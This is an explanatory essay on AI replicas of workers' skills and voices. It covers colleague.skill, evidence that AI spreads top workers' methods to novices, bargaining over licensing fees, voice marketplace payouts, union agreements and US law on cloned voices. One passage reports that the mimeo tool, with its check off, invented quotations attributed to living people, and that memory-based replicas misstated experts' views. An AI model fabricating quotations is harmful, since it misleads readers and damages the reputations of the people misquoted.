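Most workers have no fans to protect them from being replaced. A company employs an engineer or a sales manager because she can do the job, and few customers will mind if software does it equally well. A skill replica therefore only has to do the work well enough.

There is good evidence that AI can pass the methods of a company's best workers on to its novices, but much less evidence that a file modelled on one person makes an AI agent better at that person's job.

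### How colleague.skill copies a worker

The best-known tool for making skill replicas began as a spare-time project. Hou (2026) reports in the China Daily article *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote colleague.skill in four hours and released it on the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2026. He wanted to preserve what a team loses when somebody leaves. Nearly 15,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project within days, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026), but Zhou grew uncomfortable as people began to treat it as a way to replace colleagues.

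The tool can import chats from workplace apps such as Slack, Feishu and DingTalk, along with emails, PDFs and screenshots. It sorts what it extracts into two text files, work.md for the colleague's procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and persona.md for how the colleague talks and deals with people. A third file, SKILL.md, combines them.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the paper Zhou wrote with colleagues, gives the example of an engineer who reviews other people's code. An agent following her file might check login security, the handling of user input and possible leaks of sensitive data before smaller faults. The agent normally loads only a short description of each installed skill, and loads the full instructions when the user asks for them or the task seems to match. Users can also load the work instructions without the personality. If the replica gets something wrong, they can object in ordinary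 language ("he would not say that"), and the tool rewrites the files and keeps the old version.

colleague.skill only writes instructions for an existing AI model and doesn't retrain it, so the replica can draw only on the records and on what the model can already do. Chinese users call copying a colleague "distillation", a term borrowed from machine learning, where it usually means training a small model on the output of a larger one.

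*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* does not claim that the files reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work. The best available test is in *mimeo*, which examined similar files built from the public work of four experts. An agent with a file loaded correctly answered all 20 obscure questions about what the experts had said, while agents working from memory answered at most 10. However, the questions came from the same material as the files, and a simple keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17 of them.

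The two tests of judgement were too easy to show whether an expert's file helps with difficult decisions. Agents found 94–97% of the problems planted in a set of engineering tasks whether or not they had a file, and scored 94–100% on 16 new scenarios. When the agent could choose whether to open the file, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

Whether the file adds anything matters a lot to the worker. If an agent does her job just as well without it, she loses the work to a general AI tool, much as an actor might lose it to a synthetic performer, and withholding her records won't save her job. If the agent needs something that only she knows, such as why one client always gets a discount, the employer loses something if she refuses. But a file of such knowledge goes out of date unless somebody updates it.

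### Replicas that stay after the worker leaves

The case that drew most attention to the practice involved a gaming media company in Shandong, in eastern China. The company built a replica of a former employee from his chat logs, documents and working habits, according to Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026). The replica introduced itself to staff as his digital avatar and invited questions. An anonymous source at the company said the man had agreed to the replica. It could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare slides and send calendar invitations, but the source said it wasn't as smart as he was.

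He had already resigned, so he did not lose that job to the replica. If the replica reduced the need for a successor, whoever the company would have hired lost work, and his consent did not help that person.

Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after she resigned that her old employer was using an AI clone of her voice in its advertisements without her consent, according to Caixin. She now spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report the advertisements, but new ones soon replace those the platforms delete. Like the narrator Shen Anyu, she has to find the copies herself. Caixin does not report how much the company saved or how much she might have earned.

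Other employers collect expertise while people still work for them. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Caixin that their team had turned its experience into AI skills for reviewing code. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI system to write more like a person, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself.

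In April 2026, Meta began recording employees' mouse clicks, typing and screens to train AI agents. Employees could not opt out, and the company was laying people off at the time, according to Caixin. An agent trained on thousands of people's clicks would not be a replica in the sense used here, because it would not be recognisable as any one of them, but it could still take over their work.

### Passing the best workers' methods to novices

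Customer support offers the clearest evidence that pooled records of this kind can transfer skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An AI firm had trained a model on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The model suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

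The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had only two trainers and a limited budget. This let the researchers compare changes in performance among workers with and without the tool, much as Koenig did for places with and without television. Managers decided who went first, which could have skewed the comparison if they favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But the gains were at least as large when the researchers used only the date the tool first reached each team, and a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

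With the tool, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The less skilled workers also began to write more like the best ones.

The novices kept some of the skill. When the AI system broke down, workers who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but those who had mostly ignored its suggestions did not.

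The best workers, whose methods the model had learned, gained little. Their customer ratings and the share of problems they solved fell slightly, perhaps because the model's suggestions distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate answer instead of thinking of a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI disrupted top performers' routines.

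Even a top performer whose own work is unaffected can lose bargaining power. Suppose a novice solves 1.5 problems an hour and an expert solves 3. If the tool makes the novice 36% faster, the novice solves about 2. The expert used to be worth twice as much to the employer as the novice, and is now worth only about one and a half times as much. The star narrator faced the same problem when her rivals got replicas of their own, but here the expert's own work helped the novice catch up.

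Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay and did not report whether the top performers were paid for what the model learned from them. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical worker's take-home pay. They thought the tool might have increased some bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour, but warned that companies often raise the targets when too many people meet them. If that happened here, the best workers would have had to meet tougher targets because their methods had helped everyone else. MIT News noted in 2023 that a Wired reporter had asked whether the best workers should be compensated, and the researchers suggest that future pay schemes may need to reward people for producing training data.

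The study also could not show what happened to jobs. The researchers roughly calculated that the company could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work, although better service might have led customers to ask more. The tool was built on GPT-3, an early language model, and a person still handled every reply. A current model could handle many of these chats alone, which would threaten the novices as well as the experts.

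### How workers hold back what they know

Within days of colleague.skill's success, an AI product manager named Deng Xiaoxian published a tool to defeat it. Her "anti-distillation skill" removes the useful parts of a document that an employer has asked for while keeping its tone professional. Hou describes how China Daily tested it on advice about opening a feature article. The original advice was to put a character in a specific scene and let dialogue or a decision reveal the theme. The tool replaced this with a statement that openings can take different forms, depending on the desired effect.

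Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while holding back the skills that are hardest to replace, according to Caixin. Both tools work only on documents that employees write to record their skills. An employer that already has years of someone's chats and emails can build the replica from those instead. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which 75% of American firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms said workers could not opt out.

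People do become more protective of their data once they understand how companies might use it. In a later version of the study, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, Cullen and colleagues showed 971 online survey takers one of two videos, only one of which explained that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. The researchers then offered participants $10 for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

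Refusing cost these people real money, but most of them answer surveys for side income, while an employee who refuses to document her work may be risking her main income.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing for something closer to professional expertise. Each worked through a realistic problem from their own field, such as a customer demanding a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve, then explained their reasoning and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. An AI model turned all this into a draft skill, which the participant could correct. The researchers then asked whether the participant's organisation could reuse the material, telling 31 randomly assigned participants that other professionals would use it and the other 30 that AI systems would.

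Of the 31 participants asked about reuse by people, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 asked about reuse by AI (76.7%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the sample was small. Participants gave broadly similar answers when the researchers asked to put the material into a real repository.

People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, rating this risk 4.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.1 in the other group. They also expected less control over how others would interpret what they had said. Five of them raised the fear of being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. Promising credit, or a right to correct or withdraw the material later, would have increased their willingness to share more than the other group's.

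Still, about three quarters agreed to let AI use their knowledge. They may have agreed partly because they had spent about an hour on an imaginary case, and nobody's job depended on what they gave away. In a real workplace, people would have more reason to refuse, but they would also find it harder to say no to a boss.

### Managers and experts who copy themselves

Some people make their own replicas. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, presented an AI avatar of himself in 2021, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has released one too. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined what would happen if such clones became common. Participants thought a clone could attend meetings, pass on information, do routine tasks and give staff guidance when the manager was busy.

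Workshop participants worried about who would answer for a clone's decisions, and whether staff would trust messages that might not come from their boss. Both managers and workers feared becoming replaceable. Some participants expected companies to need fewer layers of management. For example, a senior executive with a clone might supervise 40 people instead of ten, and the middle managers who used to supervise the rest would lose their jobs to the executive's clone. These are informed guesses, since nobody observed any clones in use during the workshops.

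An expert can also sell access to a replica. Companies such as Delphi train chatbots and avatars on a person's speeches, meetings and other material. Delphi raised $16 million in June 2025, which shows that investors expect a market but doesn't show whether experts earn much from their replicas.

Whether an expert gains from a replica depends on who subscribes to it. Suppose a consultant sells 20 hours of advice a month at $300 an hour, and subscribers pay $20 a month for a replica of her. If all her clients switch to the replica, she needs 300 subscribers to replace her $6,000, and more once the company running it takes its share. If her clients stay and the subscribers are people who couldn't have afforded her, everything she receives from the replica is extra income. But some of those subscribers might otherwise have hired a cheaper consultant, who would lose work to her replica.

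Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, could not make that choice because he died on March 24, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Humans Distilled*). Soon afterwards somebody posted "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" on GitHub, saying that it drew on his books, interviews and other public material and could answer questions in his voice. Qian and Yu (2026) point out in *When workers become 'skills'* that people may mistake such answers for the person's own opinions, although the person has no way to correct them. A family might follow the replica's advice on choosing a degree because they trust Zhang Xuefeng, even though he never gave that advice.

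The writing-software company Grammarly offered an expert-review feature that named real writers without asking them, which led to a lawsuit. The writers did not have to supply anything, so they could not hold back material the way an employee can hold back her notes. In the *mimeo* tests, AI judges recognised an expert from a profile a model had written from memory at least as easily as from one based on the expert's work. A company can therefore imitate a well-known writer by giving a model her name, without collecting her articles.

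Such imitations can also damage the reputations experts depend on for their living. Replicas written from memory misstated an expert's documented position in one to four of 20 answers. Replicas based on sources made no such errors, but *mimeo* needed a check to keep out false quotations. With the check off, it invented two of 36 quotations and attributed both to living people. The experts in its public gallery cannot review, correct or remove their own profiles.

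If her contract allows, someone who sells her own replica can at least set a price, correct its mistakes and stop offering it. In the United States, people copied without permission may have to rely on the right of publicity.

### Who owns know-how, work records and persona?

Under employment law in many countries, workers can generally take their skill and experience to a new job, but not their employer's trade secrets. The employer usually owns the documents and code they produced in their old job. Hou reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, made a similar distinction between work data, which a company may own, and the broader abilities someone builds up over years.

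Skill replicas blur the distinction between an employee's documents and her know-how because they extract the know-how from the documents. A company that owns ten years of an engineer's code reviews may be able to reconstruct much of how she reviews code. Qian and Yu argue that existing law largely doesn't cover what the company has gained. Data-protection law covers personal information and intellectual-property law covers authored works, but an unwritten way of making decisions is neither.

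A worker has a stronger claim to her persona, meaning the voice, face or manner by which people recognise her. Legal experts cited by Caixin say an employment contract does not automatically allow the employer to use these indefinitely. In China, a recognisable AI copy may infringe the person's rights under the Civil Code. Li Yao could rely on this argument because anyone who knows her can recognise the voice as hers. The argument would be much harder to apply to a file of instructions for an agent on how she edits video.

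Chinese law may also restrict the use of the records themselves. Song Xiaoran, a Beijing lawyer, told Caixin that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal personnel management and requires their explicit consent. But workers find it extremely difficult to prove that a company used their particular data. A court in Hangzhou has ruled that a company could not use AI's efficiency to justify dismissing a worker or cutting their pay by 40%, and awarded them 261,000 yuan ($38,300). The ruling protects people against unfair dismissal but doesn't give them a share of the income from a replica.

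Giving workers full ownership of the copied expertise would be unfair to employers, who help produce it. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, note that people develop their judgement with the help of colleagues, clients and tools that the employer pays for. The employer also has to keep clients' information confidential. Workers who left used to take their methods with them in their heads and personal notes. Now, if they have taught those methods to an AI assistant on the company's computers, they still know the methods after they leave but can't use the assistant, while the company can.

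Ekelhart and colleagues describe a support worker who corrects an AI reply so that a customer in financial difficulty gets an exception to the rules. The system logs the correction, and a quality team saves it as a model answer. Engineers then use it to train the assistant, which later becomes part of a new one. At first the company could find and delete the worker's contribution, but training spreads it through the numbers that make up the model, and nobody can then reliably remove it. Requiring the company to delete its logs after 90 days would not help if engineers had trained on them in the second week.

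European law covers little of what happens when a worker's skill is copied. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people take with them personal data they supplied, but not what a system has inferred from it. Its right to erasure has exceptions for records employers must keep. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, and those records do not have to show which worker contributed what.

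Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want companies to record who contributed each item when it enters the system and to agree on a procedure for dividing the material when somebody leaves. For example, a note might say that a particular client pays late and that late payers should be asked for a deposit. The system could store the general lesson separately from the client's name, so that the worker could take the lesson and the company keep the name. Nobody has yet shown that software can separate the two reliably.

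## Who keeps the money a replica earns?

At least five parties can claim a share of what a replica earns: the person copied, her agent, the firm that makes or hosts the replica, the employer or studio that uses it, and customers, who gain if prices fall. For an audiobook, the author or publisher who owns the book is a sixth. Under published terms, the person copied usually gets a small share. For example, when a narrator's replica reads a book for Audible on a royalty basis, the narrator receives 12.5% of the revenue, the book's owner 37.5% and Audible 50%.

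The fee for a voice depends partly on how good the voice is and partly on what each side would get if they failed to agree.

### How the alternatives set the fee

Suppose a narrator earns $30,000 from live work that a replica would end, and the replica is worth $100,000 to a buyer. A deal would make them $70,000 better off in total. If they split that gain equally, the buyer pays her $65,000, which covers the $30,000 she gives up and her $35,000 share of the gain.

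Now suppose narrators with similar voices have already licensed theirs. She loses her live work whether or not she signs. The buyer can use a rival's voice instead, and hers is worth only $20,000 more than that. She accepts half, $10,000, because refusing would leave her with nothing.

The rival voices account for most of the drop. If her live work had disappeared but the buyer had no other voice to use, she would have received half of $100,000. Competition from the similar voice accounts for the other $40,000 of the drop.

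Economists call this way of dividing a gain Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. In general,

fee = s + α(V − s − b)

where V is what the replica is worth to the buyer, s is what the seller gets without a deal, b is what the buyer gets without one, and α is the seller's share of the gain. An equal split means that α is ½. A company that makes the same offer to thousands of narrators and haggles with none of them can push α much lower. At 0.1, the first narrator would get $37,000 and the later one $2,000.

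Each narrator who licenses a replica weakens the next one's bargaining position, so a group can lose from deals that every member was right to accept. Suppose ten narrators each earn $30,000, and a single licensed replica would end live work for all of them. The first voice is worth $100,000 to the buyer, and each further voice adds $20,000. If they sell one at a time, the first gets $65,000 and the other nine get $10,000 each. The total is $155,000, about half the $300,000 they used to earn. If they decided together, they would refuse, because all ten voices are worth only $280,000 to the buyer, less than they earn from live work. But any one of them could then more than double her income by selling alone, and an eleventh narrator or a good synthetic voice would make their refusal useless.

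An agent who takes a 10% commission and represents only the first narrator gains from the deal, because her commission rises from $3,000 to $6,500. If she represented all ten narrators, her commission would fall from $30,000 to $15,500, so she would have a reason to hold out.

Employees are often in a weaker bargaining position because the employer already has their records. Suppose a skill replica of an engineer would save her company $40,000 if she helped build it, and $34,000 if the company built it from only her old emails and code reviews. Her cooperation adds $6,000, and splitting that equally gives her $3,000. If she could lose her job for refusing, she may get nothing.

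The buyer may then pass its savings on to its customers. If competitors have equally good replicas, they undercut one another, as the two equal stars did in the audiobook pricing example.

### One person's data reveals another's

Economists first worked out this problem for personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that wants to learn about two very similar users. Information about each user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she is willing to sell. Her data reveals almost everything about the second user, who then has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's data also reveals the first user, so the first user's price drops too. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing, however much the second user values her privacy.

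In this model, a user asks to be paid only for what her own data adds to what the platform could already infer about her. Someone who would want $50 to give up all her privacy will sell her data for $5 if other people's data has already revealed 90% of what hers would, and she gets nothing for that 90%.

The first narrator did much better than the first user because she expected the others not to sign. If she had expected a rival to sign the following week, she could not have counted on keeping her $30,000, and she would have accepted less. In the model, each user correctly expects the other to sell.

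More buyers may not help, since Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and can make people worse off. They find that a tax on data sales sometimes helps, and they propose an intermediary that would remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. This would be hard with voices, because the warm, clear delivery a buyer wants from one narrator is shared by many others.

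*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data adds less, and the company ends up capturing the whole value of the information. When consumers are alike and the producer would use the data to set personal prices, the company prefers to sell the data without names attached.

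Both models concern lost privacy or higher prices for shoppers, not lost work. How well they apply to replicas depends on how easily one voice can replace another, so they fit training-video narrators well but film stars poorly.

### A single powerful buyer

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to creative work that a single AI firm buys for training. The firm sets the prices, and creators decide how much effort to make. Some creators are original, while others follow common trends and largely repeat what the firm can get elsewhere.

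In a simple example with invented numbers, each hour of an original creator's work is worth $100 to the firm. She needs at least $10 to make her first hour worth the effort, $20 for her second, and so on, so ideally she would work ten hours. But the firm pays the same rate for every hour, and to get ten hours it would have to offer $100 an hour and make no profit. It makes the most profit, $250, by offering $50 an hour. At that rate she works five hours, half the ideal amount.

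Dai and colleagues find that any creator whose work owes almost nothing to common trends also makes half the ideal effort. In a very large market of identical, ordinary creators, each makes about 79% of the ideal effort. Their work overlaps so much that even the ideal effort is small, and the firm gains little by reducing it further. Dai and colleagues call this difference an "originality penalty", but stress that the firm does not necessarily pay original creators a lower rate. A distinctive narrator can still charge more than one who sounds like many others, but her pay falls further short of what would make the ideal effort worthwhile for her.

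Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together. In the example, it could charge the firm $100 an hour for ten hours and give back a fixed $250. The firm would still make $250. The creator would receive $750 for work that cost her $550 in effort, leaving her $200, compared with $100 when the firm sets the rate. Without the fixed payment, an hourly rate high enough to get ten hours of work would leave the firm with no profit.

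The proposal assumes that the intermediary knows how original everyone is and acts faithfully for them. Dai and colleagues add that this kind of joint bargaining would probably need an antitrust exemption under US law. Their model also fits replicas imperfectly, because a cloning firm may need only a few hours of recordings of a person and no further effort from them. The model is more useful for predicting whether people will spend years developing a distinctive voice or style if one powerful buyer sets the price.

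### What voice marketplaces pay

ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where people upload clones of their voices and earn money when customers use them. The company says it had paid out $11 million by November 2025 and over $22 million six months later, when more than 10,400 people were earning from it. That averages about $1,060 each over those six months, or $176 a month. The company does not publish a median, which is probably much lower.

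A few people earn far more. Simon Patrick, an audiobook producer, makes a full-time living from his British voice, "Christopher". Jessica Anne Bogart, who has voiced characters in animated series, says she earned more from the marketplace than from the previous five years of her acting career. ElevenLabs chose these stories to get more people to offer their voices, and it doesn't say how much either person earned.

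Most people earn little because the rates are low. In a 2025 guide, ElevenLabs put the base rate at $0.03 per 1,000 characters, so a ten-minute video script brings in about 27 cents. People whose voices had a quality badge or a rare accent could charge up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters.

A 70,000-word novel has about 400,000 characters, which would earn the voice's owner $12 at the base rate and $80 at the top rate. ElevenLabs says that an author can produce a whole audiobook for under $100, and that Patrick faced a price of more than $3,000 for a conventional recording. An author who would otherwise have paid $3,000 saves at least $2,900, which is nearly all the gain. At the base rate, ElevenLabs keeps up to $88 after paying the voice's owner, and has to cover its costs from that. A narrator who would have received $1,500 of the $3,000 would need 125 such books at the base rate to earn as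 much from her clone.

Patrick's own case is different, because he was publishing his daughter's novels and could not afford the $3,000. No narrator lost that job.

ElevenLabs also controls most of the terms that affect earnings. Its rewards depend on "factors that we determine", including the customer's price plan. According to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*, a voice's owner earns nothing when customers on free plans use it. Owners can get a higher rate by agreeing to a longer notice period for withdrawing their voice, up to two years, but they cannot shorten it later. Someone with a two-year notice period therefore has little leverage if rates fall.

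Customers can also upload a recording and search the marketplace for similar voices. This makes it easier to find a close substitute, and having one is what let the buyer cut the narrator's fee from $50,000 to $10,000 in the bargaining example.

Investors valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). The company had paid voice owners a total of 0.2% of that amount through its marketplace. The comparison is rough, because a valuation reflects hopes for future profits from all of a company's products. Investors, including the actors Jamie Foxx and Eva Longoria, can gain regardless of which voices customers choose.

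### Audiobook replicas

Audible's production marketplace, ACX, has been testing narrator replicas with a small group of American narrators. The narrator chooses which books her replica reads and corrects its pronunciation and pacing. Under a royalty deal on Audible's older terms, she receives 10% for the first seven years and the book's owner receives 30%. On the newer terms, those shares are 12.5% and 37.5%, according to ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders*.

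Audible pays a total royalty of 50% on books it sells exclusively, up from 40% under the older terms, according to ACX's *Audible's New Royalty Model*. Audible keeps the rest. For live narration, the narrator and the book's owner split the royalty equally, according to Narration Box, a company that sells AI voices. The table applies that split to the newer rates.

| Who gets each $100 of revenue | Narrator | Book's owner | Audible |
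|---|---|---|---|
| Live narration, newer terms | $25.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| Replica, newer terms | $12.50 | $37.50 | $50.00 |
| Replica, older terms | $10.00 | $30.00 | $60.00 |

Using a replica halves the narrator's share, and the book's owner receives the difference. Audible's percentage stays the same, but Audible earns more if replicas bring it more books to sell.

The narrator may still earn more per hour. Suppose a book pays her $1,000 in royalties if she spends 60 hours reading it herself, and $500 if she spends 15 hours correcting her replica. Using the replica doubles her hourly pay from about $17 to $33. Her total income rises only if she finds more than twice as many books, some of which might otherwise have gone to other narrators.

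A fixed percentage can also end up being worth less money. Audible takes each subscriber's fee, minus discounts, taxes and other charges, and divides it among the titles that subscriber listened to. If replicas add many titles but few new subscribers, the average title earns less, and so does its narrator.

### Union agreements with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA has negotiated some terms that individual narrators would struggle to get. Its August 2024 agreement with Narrativ, a company that connects advertisers with voice replicas, lets actors set their own prices, provided they charge at least the union minimum for audio commercials (The Star, *Hollywood union strikes deal for advertisers to replicate actors' voices with AI*, 2024). That minimum stops actors from undercutting one another until prices fall to the cost of running the software.

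SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024) also required Narrativ to ask for the performer's consent for each brand and to suspend new uses during a strike. If she ended the licence, Narrativ had to delete the replica and the recordings used to make it. Being able to require deletion gives her something to bargain with after she has signed. The addendum ran until March 31, 2025, when the two sides were due to discuss renewing it.

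SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) covers performers whose voices nobody will recognise. Ethovox is building a general speech model from many performers' recordings, and other companies can then use the model as a base for replicas. Performers receive at least $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour. They also share at least 3.6% of the model's gross revenue, in proportion to the hours of audio each has supplied. Ethovox also pays an amount equal to 18.75% of both payments into the union's health and retirement plans.

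Ethovox keeps about 96% of the revenue before its other costs, under a contract that SAG-AFTRA said "leads the field in performer compensation". Each performer's share could be very small. If 1,000 performers each recorded for four hours, each would earn $1,451 in session fees. If the model then brought in $10 million, each performer's share of the revenue would be $360. The model would have to bring in about $40 million before the revenue share matched the session fees. Each performer who joins later reduces everyone else's share, unless the extra recordings bring in more revenue.

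The contract protects performers against some ways of hiding revenue. The 3.6% applies before Ethovox deducts any costs, and if a customer pays with something other than money, Ethovox has to estimate the payment's value. The union can inspect unredacted accounts, and penalties for late payment can eventually double the sum owed. If Ethovox sells the model, performers' consent lapses until the new owner accepts the same terms and the union approves. The agreement was due to expire on October 31, 2025 unless both sides extended it.

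### A single payment or a royalty

A royalty can pay a narrator less than a one-time fee, although ElevenLabs describes one-time fees as the standard model for voice work and presents its marketplace as an improvement. Narrators on ACX can choose an hourly fee, a royalty or a mixture of the two for each book their replica reads, according to ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025). If an author offered $100 per finished hour for a ten-hour book, the narrator would get $1,000. A 12.5% royalty would match that only if the book brought in $8,000. Based on the 2025 sales figures, the average American audiobook title brought in about $3,240 that year, which would earn the narrator $405 in royalties. Most titles would pay less, since a few best-sellers pull up the average.

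Authors also know more than narrators about how well their books are likely to sell. An author who expects a hit would rather pay the narrator a fee and keep the royalties, while one who expects few sales would rather share the royalties. A narrator who accepts every royalty offer may therefore end up with books that sell less well.

A performer also loses future royalties if nobody is left to pay them, but she keeps any buyout she has already received. Replica Studios, an Australian company, had signed an agreement with SAG-AFTRA to license voices and pay the actors. It shut down on June 30, 2025 after failing to become profitable, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*. SAG-AFTRA could ask Ethovox for financial guarantees to reduce the risk of losing royalties, but someone who uploads her voice to a marketplace is unlikely to get any.

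With a royalty, as with a residual, neither side has to guess how often the buyer will use the replica. A large royalty might also persuade a publisher to hire a person for some books, which a buyout gives it no reason to do, but three cents per 1,000 characters is too little to have that effect.

A performer could ask for a fee large enough to cover the live work she expects to lose, a royalty on each use, and an end date for the licence. She is less likely to get these terms if the buyer already has many similar voices.

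None of these arrangements pays the narrator who loses work to somebody else's replica. The published figures don't show how much live work the people with replicas gave up, so a $22 million payout could be extra income or a fraction of what they lost.

Every fee in the bargaining example also depends on the buyer needing permission. If a company could lawfully clone the first narrator's voice from recordings already online, it would get the $100,000 without a deal and have no reason to pay her. She would still lose her $30,000.

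## What does US law let a copied person forbid?

The United States has no general federal law against copying someone's voice or face. To forbid a copy, a narrator must rely mainly on her state's right of publicity and her contract with whoever recorded her. Copyright helps if somebody copies a recording or text, but it doesn't cover the voice or style behind it. None of these gives her a claim when a client replaces her with a licensed copy of somebody else, or with a synthetic voice that resembles nobody.

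### A cannonball act and two imitated singers

In 1972 a reporter filmed Hugo Zacchini being shot out of a cannon at an Ohio fair, although Zacchini had asked him not to. The television station showed the whole 15-second act on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not exempt the station from having to pay him. The majority reasoned that people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to buy a ticket. It compared Zacchini's claim to patent and copyright law, which reward the effort of creating something.

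*Zacchini* treats the loss of a paying audience as a legal injury, the one that matters most for displacement. But the station broadcast a film of a real performance, and the case does not decide whether Zacchini could forbid a replica that showed him in a flight he never made.

The law on imitated voices comes from two cases about advertisements. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had permission to use the song. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California law forbids an advertiser from deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

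Tom Waits refused to do commercials, so the advertising agency for the snack company Frito-Lay hired a singer who could imitate his raspy voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld awards against the companies of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Only $100,000 of this was for the market value of his services. The rest of the compensation was for his distress and the damage to his reputation.

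An ordinary narrator would struggle to use either precedent, because her voice isn't widely known and a client who clones it for a training video isn't using it to advertise.

Copyright also leaves people free to imitate a performer's sound or an author's style. The federal Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely, as long as they don't copy the actual recorded sounds. Copyright in a novel covers the author's wording and, to some extent, her plot and characters, but not her style, so the first writer of terse detective stories could not have used it to stop others from writing them.

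### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed American ruling on cloned voices concerns two New York voice actors who were not famous. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took jobs on the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020 from people who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. According to the legal blog post *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (ROP stands for right of publicity), Lehrman said he asked for and received an employee's guarantee that Lovo would use his recordings only for its research project. Sage said she was told that she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside the company would hear the recordings. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

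The two actors later heard a podcast episode whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was selling Lehrman's voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman", and that it had played Sage's original recording next to the clone of her voice in a pitch to investors. They sued on behalf of themselves and other voice actors.

On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which of their 16 claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so he did not find that Lovo had broken the law. The table groups the claims using the blog post and *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

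| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Allowed | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Allowed | Lovo used recognisable copies of the actors' voices to promote its business |
| New York consumer protection law | Allowed | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Allowed | Lovo played the recording itself in its marketing |
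| Copyright, training the AI | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain how training copies a recording |
| Copyright, speech made by the clones | Dismissed | The clones imitated the recordings but did not reproduce them |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Dismissed | Customers who used the clones had not copied the recordings either |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices were the product for sale, not a brand, and Lovo openly sold them as clones |
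| Fraud, unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | These repeated other claims or failed for the same reasons |

The contract claim is simple and did not require a formal contract. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that Oetken accepted chat messages between people using screen names as a written agreement. Fiverr's standard terms also helped the claim, because they require extra payment for commercial or broadcast use and Lovo had not paid for either. A contract binds only the people who made it, though, so this claim would not work against a stranger who cloned Lehrman from a podcast.

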